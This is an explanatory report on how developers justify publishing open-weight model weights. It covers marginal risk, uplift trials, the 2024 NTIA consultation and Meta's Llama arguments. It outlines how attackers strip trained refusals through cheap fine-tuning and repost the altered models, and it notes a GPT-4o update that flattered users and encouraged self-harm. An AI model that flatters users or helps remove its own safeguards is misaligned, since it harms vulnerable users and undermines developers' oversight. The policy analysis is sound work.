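# How AI developers justify releasing open-weight models

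## What does a developer have to show to justify releasing model weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are among the best known. Their developers could instead have kept the weights on their own servers and sold access, as Anthropic does with Claude. Publishing the weights lets researchers, small firms and public bodies study and adapt a capable system, but it also gives that system to fraudsters and attackers, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

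A developer offers a net-benefit justification when it publishes a model's weights and argues publicly that the good of doing so outweighs the harm. These justifications follow no common pattern. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each developer decides whether to release solely on its own judgement, with no shared standard. Readers need to know what release changes before they can judge a developer's case.

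### What the weights are, and what changes on release

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers it uses in those calculations, and a large model has billions of them. During training, the developer runs the model on large amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The weights therefore store what the model has learned, and anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data or training code, which is why the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these releases from open-source software.

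The usual alternative to releasing weights is to offer access through the company's servers. Users send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one piece of software call another), and the weights stay with the company. The company can see the traffic, filter requests, close an abuser's account, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. A 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, describes what changes when people can download the weights. They can adapt the model beyond anything its developer planned and run it on their own machines without sending anyone their data. The developer can no longer see how they use it or stop them. The same changes can help or harm, since running a model privately lets a hospital keep patient records in the building but also lets a fraudster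 work unobserved.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate how developers lose control of a model when they release its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, a public library of models, can delete a listing, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep circulating. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point at which anyone could stop distribution. Because released weights can't be recalled, a developer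 with limited evidence about a model has a reason to wait, and can still release it later.

Safeguards also weaken on release. Some are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and anyone who runs the model themselves can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer trains into the model. An attacker can undo these by fine-tuning, which means briefly training the model further on a small set of examples in which it complies. This works because it changes the same weights that produce the refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) estimates that it takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive, but Casper and colleagues report that the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning in attacks by other teams. Removing dangerous material from the training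 data works better, though the model can still use that material if someone supplies it, for example in a textbook.

Closed models are vulnerable too, since some companies let customers fine-tune them through an API, but the provider can detect the attack and cut off the attacker. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that with open weights, a single skilled team can strip the safeguards and repost the model for people with no skill to download. Petropoulos and colleagues count thousands of such versions on Hugging Face.

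### Marginal risk, baseline and uplift

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools, so harm that people would have done anyway does not count against the release. The developer picks the models or tools that serve as the baseline.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for estimating the marginal risk of open models, one kind of misuse at a time. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, gathers evidence of what open models add, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties. The paper applies this procedure to two cases. For finding software flaws, the marginal risk looked low, because attackers and defenders already had automated tools and nobody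 had shown that criminals were using open models for the job. The paper reached the opposite conclusion for sexualised images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, there were real victims, and plausible defences were hard to find. The first conclusion is now dated, since Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents now find software flaws that nobody had discovered before.

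The case for releasing weights depends heavily on the baseline used to measure added risk. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from similar models whose weights stay private, from other technology such as search engines and small models, and from models whose weights are already available. A model may add a great deal of risk compared with a search engine but none compared with the best closed model. However, comparing it with a closed model makes release look safer than it is if the closed model's provider blocks the requests at issue. Critics also dispute how far a developer may use rivals' releases to justify its own.

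Uplift is the measured improvement in a person's performance on a task when they have the model. In an uplift trial, researchers give the model to one group and only the baseline tools to another, set both the same task and compare the results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists these trials, automated tests and expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) as the main ways to assess weapons and hacking risks. Trials come closest to measuring marginal risk, because automated tests measure only the model, not what a person could do with it. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

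### The full comparison

Marginal risk is half of a decision. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure offers no way to trade the benefits of openness against the risk, and does not count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. Benefits need the same treatment as risks, because people would enjoy some of them anyway through a hosted version. The full comparison is therefore:

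> net benefit of release = (benefits if released − benefits if withheld) − (risks if released − risks if withheld)

A positive result favours release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formal version. For each release policy *r*, Commey takes the flow of benefits *b* minus the flow of harms *H*, adds it up over time with later years counting for less (the discount rate ρ), and subtracts a one-off cost *I* for losses that nobody can undo:

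> W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

The value of *W* for a released model minus its value for a withheld one gives the bracketed comparison again, with irreversibility added to the risks.

Commey compares immediate publication with controlled access through the company and with a head start for selected defenders before everyone else gets the weights. The risk can grow even while a model stays private, because people find other routes to the same capability, such as theft, imitation or a competitor's release. Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to both, publication raises attackers' expected capability after one year by about 39% of what the model offers, and defenders' by about 50%. Small-time criminals with no other route gain nearly all of it. Each policy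 is best under some set of assumptions, so Commey's analysis is mainly useful as a list of what a developer would have to estimate. Actual delays may be shorter. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

### Threshold tests and weighing

Many companies use a simpler rule than weighing the benefits of release against the risk it adds. A threshold test permits release when risk stays below a set level, regardless of the benefits. Some versions count only the added risk. Stricter versions count the total risk if the company releases, without subtracting harm that would happen anyway.

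The two methods can disagree in either direction. For example, a hypothetical company has a model that drafts clinical notes for hospitals but can also write fraudulent letters. The company permits itself to release the weights if doing so would add less than $10 million a year in expected fraud losses. At first, nearly every hospital can use the hosted version. Later, a privacy law stops most hospitals from sending records to outside servers, and by then the company has a newer version that writes more convincing fraudulent letters.

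| Million dollars a year | Before the privacy law | After it, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if released | 60 | 60 |
| Benefits if withheld | 55 | 30 |
| Risks if released | 28 | 32 |
| Risks if withheld | 20 | 20 |
| Added benefit | 5 | 30 |
| Added risk | 8 | 12 |
| Threshold test (limit 10) | Release | Withhold |
| Weighing | −3: withhold | +18: release |

In the first case, the company passes its own test, but the release does slightly more harm than good because the hospitals already had nearly everything they needed. In the second, it fails the test and gives up $18 million a year in net benefit.

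There are still decent reasons to prefer the threshold. Benefits are hard to measure before release, and the developer has an interest in finding them large. Averages also hide disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an $8 billion loss counts as an expected loss of $8 million, the same as $8 million in steady losses from petty fraud, and a company may reasonably refuse to treat the two as equal. But whoever set the limit at $10 million had some idea, probably unwritten, of what a release is worth. Tse and colleagues, whose framework was written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, use both methods. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses certain red lines, and they tell developers to weigh added risk against added benefit when choosing how to release the rest.

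### Five parts of a complete case

Nobody can give exact values for the four quantities, but a developer can still show enough for outsiders to check its reasoning. To do that, it has to name the benefits and risks, state its baseline and decision rule, report tests that account for modification after release, and name who decides.

The benefits a developer cites should be specific to the model and result from releasing its weights. A model could make clinical notes cheaper without being open, but releasing its weights lets a hospital produce the notes on its own computers. Tse and colleagues sort the usual claims into outside scrutiny, easier research, wider adoption and innovation, and the spread of power beyond a few firms and countries. Some of these benefits require more than weights. For example, Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need the data to trace how bias passes from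 it into a model.

A developer naming a risk should specify who would do what, and with which resources, because "cyber risk" alone is too broad to test. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, so that a reader can see whether a developer tested for a lone amateur or a state programme. The risks should also include carelessness, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training without anyone intending it.

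A stated baseline lists the models and tools in the comparison, with a date. Petropoulos and colleagues call the comparison with existing models a moving target, and readers can judge how much it has changed only if the developer recorded the original baseline.

Developers have to test what the model can do after others modify it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers assess the greatest capability a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning, and set the danger level lower than for a hosted model. This testing is what developers most often leave out. When they wrote their paper, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight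 models from 2025 and early 2026 against four evaluation practices they recommend. One family met all four, and most met none.

A decision rule fixes in advance which results would stop a release, and the named decider is the person or body that applies it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. This is a threshold test, and outsiders can identify who decides. A rule may also have more than two outcomes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety, and Tse and colleagues include staged or restricted release as options between full publication and suspension.

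### Where developers make their case

Developers usually spread these five things over several documents, some of which deserve more trust than others. Technical reports and model cards carry the most weight because they give results for a particular model. Zhang describes the model card, a document released with a model that covers its design, tests and limits, as the main means of disclosure. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what results would block a release. It is good evidence of what the company promised before it saw the results, though Zhang adds that nobody knows whether such promises would hold under pressure. Laws have begun to require some of this disclosure. California's SB 53 makes frontier developers disclose how they govern and reduce risk, the EU's AI Act requires documentation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*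 lists frontier safety laws among its sources. Launch posts are the most likely place to find benefits, but developers write them to win users. Executives' essays explain a company's general attitude to openness, and submissions to governments argue over rules in which the company has a stake. These documents and joint letters can show which benefits and baselines a company has in mind, but they can't replace tests. In July 2026, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, which Fortune (2026) reported included Meta and Palantir, urged policymakers to promote open-weight models. Their letter, which Microsoft published, credits open weights with expanding opportunity, strengthening competition and extending American leadership in technology. Even if open weights do all of this, it remains an open question whether any one signatory should publish a particular model.

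## What did developers tell the US government in 2024?

In February 2024, the US government asked the public what, if anything, it should do about open-weight models. Developers that publish weights replied, as did some that keep them private. The companies were arguing about policy rather than justifying particular releases, but their submissions show which benefits, risks and baselines each had in mind.

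Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights and to report back to the president. NTIA, which is part of the Commerce Department, published its questions in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, on 26 February and took comments until 27 March. Section 4.6 covered "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

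NTIA asked nine numbered questions, most of them in several parts. They covered what "open" should mean, how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, how the risks and benefits of publishing weights compare with those of keeping them private, whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, and what role the government should play. One part of question 7 asked for methods of deciding on release "that balance both benefits and risks", as a net-benefit justification must. NTIA's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, gives the number of comments as 332, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives it as 362. The Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, summarised many of the comments.

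### What the developers argued

Meta (2024), OpenAI (2024) and Hugging Face (2024) wrote detailed submissions from different positions in the industry. Meta was giving away Llama 2 under a licence that banned some uses. OpenAI sold access to its best models but kept their weights private. Hugging Face made its money hosting other people's models.

| | Meta | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
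| Benefits claimed | US leadership, competition, outside scrutiny, research | Research on how models work inside, local use, adaptation | Independent evaluation, privacy, competition, research |
| Risks conceded | No patches or recall; attackers can strip safeguards | No monitoring or recall; attackers can add harmful capabilities | Sexual images of real people; some misuse that an API could block |
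| Evidence cited | Projects built on Llama 2; red-teaming by over 350 people | Its GPT-2 and GPT-3 releases; hackers caught using its API; a study of biological threats | Value of open-source software; research that needed weights |
| Baseline | Existing technology and closed models | Mainly fixed risk levels in its own framework | APIs and non-AI tools |
| Policy requested | Few limits on open weights; shared testing standards | Risk assessments for the costliest models only | Rules aimed at harmful uses, however a developer releases a model |

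Meta's main argument was about national advantage. It said that if the US restricted open models, other countries would supply them, and developers around the world would build on technology that might not reflect American values. When NTIA asked which risks were the most severe, Meta answered that the US might restrict open models while other countries kept investing in them, which is a risk of regulation rather than of how someone might use Llama.

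Much of Meta's evidence concerned AI in general. The company quoted a McKinsey estimate that foundation models could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion to the world economy, which doesn't separate open models from closed ones. It described how six federal agencies used AI, but identified only one of the systems, a NASA and IBM model that maps floods and wildfires, as an open foundation model. Other examples were more relevant to open models. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute was working on a way to match cancer patients with clinical trials using Llama 2. Researchers at the University of Maryland had developed watermarks for AI-written text using OPT, a language model that Meta released in 2022. Researchers had also found ways to plant false information in the memory of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2, and Meta made the chatbot's successor more resistant. None of these examples or estimates measures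 how much people would have lost if Meta had offered the same models only through an API.

Meta admitted that it couldn't patch a released model as a software company patches a program. It knew of no way to regain control of released weights that a determined and well-resourced group couldn't defeat. It had held back some models, including Audiobox, which generates speech and sound. Only a small group of researchers got access to Audiobox, because people could use it to impersonate someone's voice. Meta decided case by case whether to release a model and listed "business needs" among the factors. It added that publishing a model might never make business sense for some developers, since training could soon cost more than $1 billion. When NTIA asked for a method of balancing benefits and risks, Meta referred back to this discussion, but it hadn't said there how much each factor counts or what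 result would stop a release.

Before releasing Llama 2, Meta had more than 350 people try to draw harmful output from it, and checked whether it could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta's submission didn't include the results. The only tests of fine-tuned models it mentioned concerned leaks of personal information, so NTIA couldn't learn from them how dangerous Llama 2 might become if an attacker fine-tuned it.

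OpenAI explained its position by describing its past releases. In 2019, it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version, and published the full weights after it saw no significant misuse. It offered GPT-3, which was much more capable, only through an API. OpenAI said it made this change because sales would pay for its research and it could cut off people who misused the model. Its best evidence was a recent operation with Microsoft against hackers working for foreign governments, who had been using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that it could not have disrupted them if it had published the weights. However, NTIA noted that the hackers were using closed models, which suggests that attackers may choose these even when they could download an open one.

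OpenAI told NTIA that it would not deploy a model it rated "High" or "Critical" for catastrophic risk unless safeguards brought the rating down to "Medium". For open weights, it thought a developer should also test the ways a malicious group could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI tested its own gpt-oss models this way in 2025. It also thought a developer should expect such a group to remove many of the safeguards. If a model still posed severe risks, the developer could warn critical infrastructure operators and give them early access, while governments improved defences such as screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This is an argument for delaying release, since OpenAI expected the most advanced capabilities of 2024 to spread widely eventually, whatever any one company decided.

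Hugging Face was the most specific about benefits that depend on having the weights. Researchers who want to measure a model's energy use have to run it on hardware they control, and those looking for memorised text or hidden bias often need internal values that an API doesn't return. A provider can also replace a hosted model at any time, so researchers can't be sure of repeating an earlier result. Hugging Face's economic evidence is weaker. It cited research estimating that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users and costs a little over $4 billion to produce, and said that similar dynamics were extending to AI. The comparison is loose because most open-weight models come without their training data.

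Hugging Face also said that publishing weights is more dangerous than offering an API only when the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the API doesn't allow, software can recognise the misuse, and the provider's safeguards withstand simple tricks. If malware code looks just like legitimate code, for example, the provider can't block one without blocking the other, so keeping the weights private prevents little. These conditions improve on a bare comparison with closed models because they specify what a closed model's provider has to achieve before keeping the weights private makes anyone safer.

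The Open Source Initiative's summaries cover most of the other large developers. They list what the developers asked for and the benefits they claimed, but few risks they conceded, and none of the summaries mentions a test.

- Google asked for a rigorous assessment of both benefits and risks. It credited open models with lowering barriers for new developers, including those in emerging markets.
- Microsoft wanted the government to consult open-source communities before acting, and to address risks with as little damage to research as possible.
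- IBM asked the government to put the benefits of open innovation first, among them safety and national competitiveness.
- EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains and publishes models, called restrictions costly and of little benefit. It argued that people close to where a model is in use should control what it does, and that open models suit work with private medical or financial records.
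- Databricks, which sells data and AI tools to businesses, judged that the benefits substantially outweigh the marginal risks even for the most advanced models.

Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion models generate images, told NTIA that open models are vital to transparency and competition. Its submission included testimonials from developers and an annex on the economic impact of open models in the United States.

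The Initiative's list doesn't include Anthropic, the Allen Institute for AI, Mistral or Cohere. It also omits OpenAI, which did file, so a company missing from the list may still have filed. Anthropic had responded to an earlier NTIA consultation with its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), but that comment was about evaluating and auditing AI systems.

### Where they disagreed

Nearly everyone described openness as a spectrum but drew different conclusions. Meta wanted each provider to choose which parts of a model to publish. It usually withheld its training data and warned that forcing companies to share theirs would "exponentially increase risk", because the data could contain personal information. Hugging Face thought that publishing training data usually makes models safer, since outsiders can trace flaws to their source. It also proposed gated access, in which an organisation,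 ideally an independent one, approves researchers who have a good reason to use a model.

Most commenters accepted marginal risk as the right test, and NTIA reported general agreement on it. In *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), researchers filing through Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI urged policymakers to adopt it. Meta took the idea from the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which had come out the day after NTIA published its questions. Meta applied the test to phishing, in which fraudsters send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. It argued that people have done this for years without AI, and that harm occurs only when someone receives the message and acts on it. Better login security would protect people whether a person or an AI wrote the email. This argument leaves out cost and scale, because a free model that writes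 convincing messages in any language could increase the number of attacks, and so the number that succeed, even if the defences stay the same.

Meta's comparison with closed models has a similar weakness. To show that open and closed models were converging, it pointed out that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks. But GPT-3 came out in 2020, and OpenAI already had GPT-4 when Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned NTIA in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap. According to the Epoch AI figures, the best open-weight models now trail by about four months. Meta's forecast that open models would match and overtake closed ones has not yet come true, but it has held up better than Withers's warning.

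OpenAI relied less on marginal risk. It cited its own finding that GPT-4 added no significant marginal risk of biological attack, but under its framework it mainly assesses how dangerous a model is, and makes no allowance for similar models from rivals. A test of marginal risk might therefore permit a dangerous model that OpenAI's framework would block, if several such models were already public.

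The developers disagreed less about who should decide whether to release a model. Meta wanted to keep that decision, and OpenAI expected developers to assess their own models and act on the results. Neither asked for an outside body with the power to stop a release. Hugging Face noted that calls for collective decision-making boards had gone unanswered and admitted that "there is no standard for weighing risks and benefits". The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wanted the government to set risk categories and thresholds, with required safety measures for each, according to the Open Source Initiative.

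Developers also proposed different triggers for limits. OpenAI thought developers should assess catastrophic risk for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, because those would be the most capable and the assessment would cost little by comparison. Cheaper models would be exempt, since the same tests might consume a large part of their budgets. Meta rejected training compute as a measure of risk, pointing out that smaller fine-tuned models could be just as dangerous. It proposed regulating uses instead, and said it was premature to require any particular test before experts agreed on one. Databricks would have put the obligations on companies that deploy models to consumers or in high-risk settings, though such rules do little about a criminal who runs a model at home.

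### How far the arguments matched commercial interests

Most of these positions suited the company that took them. Meta didn't depend on selling access to Llama, and it benefited when outsiders improved its tools. More than 2,400 people had already contributed to PyTorch, its open-source software for building AI models. Having few limits on open weights would protect that strategy. Hugging Face needs developers to keep publishing models, and Databricks and IBM sell services that customers can build on open ones. OpenAI argued that an API is safer, and its main business was selling access to its models.

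Developers' positions didn't perfectly match their commercial interests. OpenAI had the most to gain from limits on free competitors, yet it praised open weights, asked for no ban and proposed to exempt cheaper models from assessment, including many that smaller rivals might publish. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI but still defended open-source development, although it earned money by hosting Llama on its cloud service. EleutherAI had no product to protect and took one of the firmest positions against restrictions, though publishing models is its purpose. Meta's decision to withhold Audiobox also went against its general argument.

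Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told NTIA to be wary of warnings about open models from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. The same caution applies to reassurances from companies that benefit from openness, including the start-ups the firm has invested in. A company's interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to trust the company's concessions more than the claims that favor it. For example, Meta's admission that nobody can recall released weights is better evidence than its claim that open release generally makes models safer.

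### What NTIA concluded

NTIA found too little evidence to show either that the government should restrict open weights or that it never should. It recommended that the government watch for risks and prepare to act by gathering evidence, encouraging audits and disclosure (and compelling them "if appropriate"), measuring how long open models take to match closed ones, and setting thresholds in advance. If the evidence became serious enough, the government's response could include restricting access to models.

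The agency accepted several of the developers' arguments. It agreed that open weights bring smaller organisations into AI research, let people use a model without sharing their data, and help outsiders look for flaws. It also agreed that open American models could spread American technology and strengthen ties with allies. It adopted marginal risk as its test, but it applied the same test to benefits, which the developers had rarely done, so it didn't count benefits that closed models provide equally well. Under that rule, Meta could not have used McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add trillions of dollars to the economy as an argument for publishing weights.

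NTIA didn't accept Meta's claim that open release generally reduces risk. It found that open-weight models have far fewer working safeguards. It was also cautious about the benefits for competition. Open weights could help small firms build products, but training the best models still took money and computing power that few had. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed budget for a national computing resource for researchers was $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA added that a company might publish a model to make its own technology the standard and push competitors out.

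NTIA concluded that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It thought that future models might, especially if developers trained them on specialised data. The added risk from cyberattacks was unclear. NTIA suggested that phishing and similar deception might be the largest near-term danger, whereas Meta used phishing as its example of a risk that open models don't increase. The evidence on disinformation was mixed. Creating false content is often cheap already, and some researchers thought that distributing it was harder.

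NTIA found a clear marginal risk in sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. Open image models had made these easier to produce than closed models or older software had, and the volume threatened to overwhelm police and platform moderators. NTIA named Stable Diffusion 1.5, among other models, whose training data had included images of child abuse. It has only 860 million parameters, far below the size that the executive order covered, so the harm with the best evidence came from models outside the consultation's formal scope. Hugging Face had warned of this, calling such imagery the most pressing risk and noting that the most worrying models were well under the proposed thresholds.

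There were national security arguments for and against open release. Meta had argued that it would help keep the American lead. NTIA pointed out that rival governments could download the same models, save the cost of training their own and get around American limits on chip exports. Some leading laboratories had already built similar models on Llama 2's design. NTIA couldn't establish how much this helped foreign armed forces. It also noted that applications built on American models wouldn't necessarily uphold democratic values.

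NTIA recognised that, because researchers mostly study models that are already public, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released. Its partial answer was to treat the best closed models as an early warning, because open models were likely to match them within months or years. The amount of warning depends on the length of that gap, which Meta had told NTIA nobody could estimate in general. The plan also depends on somebody testing the closed models thoroughly and on the government acting before open models catch up. NTIA also warned against using marginal risk to argue that distributing an unsafe model is wise because equally unsafe ones already exist.

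### Federal policy since the report

The US government has since given open-weight models stronger support. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the Commerce Department issued the first export controls on model weights but exempted published weights. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 later that month, and in May the department announced that it would rescind the export rule. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) then made it federal policy to encourage open-source and open-weight models. The plan left the decision to publish with the developer and proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. Much as Meta had in 2024, the plan argued that American open models could become the world's standard and spread American values. It also told the Commerce Department to study Chinese models for censorship and alignment with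 Communist Party positions.

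## How did Meta justify the Llama releases?

When Meta wrote to NTIA in 2024, it had already been defending its releases for a year. The dispute over them began in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and continued through Llama 2, 3 and 4. Meta first justified the releases with general claims about openness, and later added experiments and written rules for deciding whether to release a model.

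### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta at first released LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, saying that access would help them work on problems such as bias, toxicity and misinformation. Within days, someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, where anyone could get it.

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted much of the case for openness, including that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can download and that leaving AI to a few firms could stifle competition. But they complained that Meta appeared to have "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment", even though it must have expected wide distribution. Meta's model card and release paper had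 little on testing beyond measurements of bias. The senators noted that LLaMA would write a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, while OpenAI's ChatGPT refused.

They asked how Meta had balanced the risk of wider distribution against its aim of helping safety research, and who had made the decision. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API instead, and whether it had a policy on when a model becomes too capable to publish. Anyone assessing a claim that a release's benefits outweigh its risks would need the same answers.

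Zuckerberg declined to comment, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source AI*, but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. Others defended the release. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, didn't consider it an unacceptable risk, because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He added that it had made little difference, since a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had just published a better model, Falcon. But LLaMA had been circulating for about three months by then, so Falcon shows at most that LLaMA's marginal risk didn't last long. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open copy of LLaMA's training data, argued that spammers had much cheaper ways to write spam. His argument is better because it compares LLaMA with tools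 that spammers already had.

### The arguments for Llama 2

Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 to the public for research and commercial use. Zuckerberg's main reason was that a more open field would make faster progress. Meta also argued that openness would make AI safer, because thousands of developers would stress-test the model and find problems, and Meta would learn from how they used it (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*).

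This was a real benefit, but Meta gave no estimate of its size. Meta also cited adversarial testing by outsiders and a use policy that prohibited crime and warfare, though it could do little to enforce the policy on private copies. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had already said that within a few years it would be "completely obvious" that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

### Zuckerberg's 2024 essay

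On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1. Its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, was the first open model that Meta described as being at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that releasing weights was good for developers, Meta and the world.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote that developers need to adapt models to their own data, avoid depending on a single supplier, keep sensitive information to themselves and control their costs. He said running Llama 3.1 405B costs about half as much as using a closed model such as GPT-4o. Most of these benefits require access to the weights. The saving is a weaker argument for release, because a company could also cut the price of its API.

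Mark Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama would protect Meta from the kind of dependence it has on Apple, whose iPhone software limits what Meta can build and whose App Store takes a share of its revenue. If developers made Llama the industry standard, he reasoned, no rival could put Meta in the same position over AI. TIME reported his suggestion that closed providers might warn about open models because, unlike Meta, they need to sell access to their own. His account of Meta's motives was unusually frank, but it describes a business strategy that Meta could change if it stopped benefiting the company.

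He claimed that open models would benefit the world by giving more people access to AI, keeping power from concentrating in a few companies, and making society safer. To support the safety claim, he distinguished unintentional harm from intentional harm. Unintentional harm happens when a system causes harm that nobody running it wants, such as by giving bad medical advice. He put most of people's concerns about AI in this category, including fears that a future system might pursue its goals at humanity's expense. Intentional harm happens when someone uses a model to hurt others.

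Zuckerberg argued that open models should cause less unintentional harm because more people can examine them, and that open-source software had historically been more secure for this reason. The comparison only partly works, because a programmer can read faulty code and propose a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way. Meta had also admitted to NTIA four months earlier that it couldn't patch a released model.

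On intentional harm, he argued that the starting point should be whether the models help an attacker more than a search engine does, because they learn from information that is already on the internet. He also argued that if everyone had access to models of the same generation, governments and large companies could use their far greater computing power to stop less well-equipped criminals.

That argument is plausible for spam or software flaws, where a defender with more computers can check more messages or code. It is less convincing for biological weapons. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that some of the "large actors" are authoritarian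 governments, and that countries with weak institutions would suffer most from AI-assisted attacks.

Zuckerberg also answered the worry that open models would help China. He argued that most technology companies couldn't stop a determined state from stealing their weights, so closing American models would mainly keep them from start-ups, universities and small businesses. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was to give the models away. Zuckerberg had a point about marginal risk, since releasing a model adds less risk if a state would steal it anyway. But his argument doesn't cover people who couldn't steal the weights, including most fraudsters.

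### The hacking study

Meta tested whether Llama 3 helped attackers more than the internet alone, the same baseline Zuckerberg used in his essay. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports two uplift studies, one on hacking and one on chemical and biological weapons. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the hacking study in detail.

Meta recruited its own staff for the study, and 62 of the 141 volunteers were eligible and completed it. Meta classed 31 of them as experts because they had experience in offensive security. The other 31 were novices, who had technical backgrounds but little or no such experience. Each person had an hour to attack each of two practice computers on Hack The Box, a hacking-simulation service. They had a search engine for the first hour, and for the second they also had a chatbot running an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B. Meta randomised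 which computer each person attacked first.

An attack had four phases: scanning the target, finding a weakness, getting in, and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their reports against records of what they had typed.

| | 31 novices | 31 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with Llama | +22% (from 32 to 39) | −6% |
| Average time saved on phases completed both times | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
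| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Said Llama reduced mental effort | 22 | 13 |
| Said they learned faster or more efficiently | 22 | 17 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Meta's p-value was not below 0.05, so it reported no significant uplift. No novice completed all four phases, with or without Llama.

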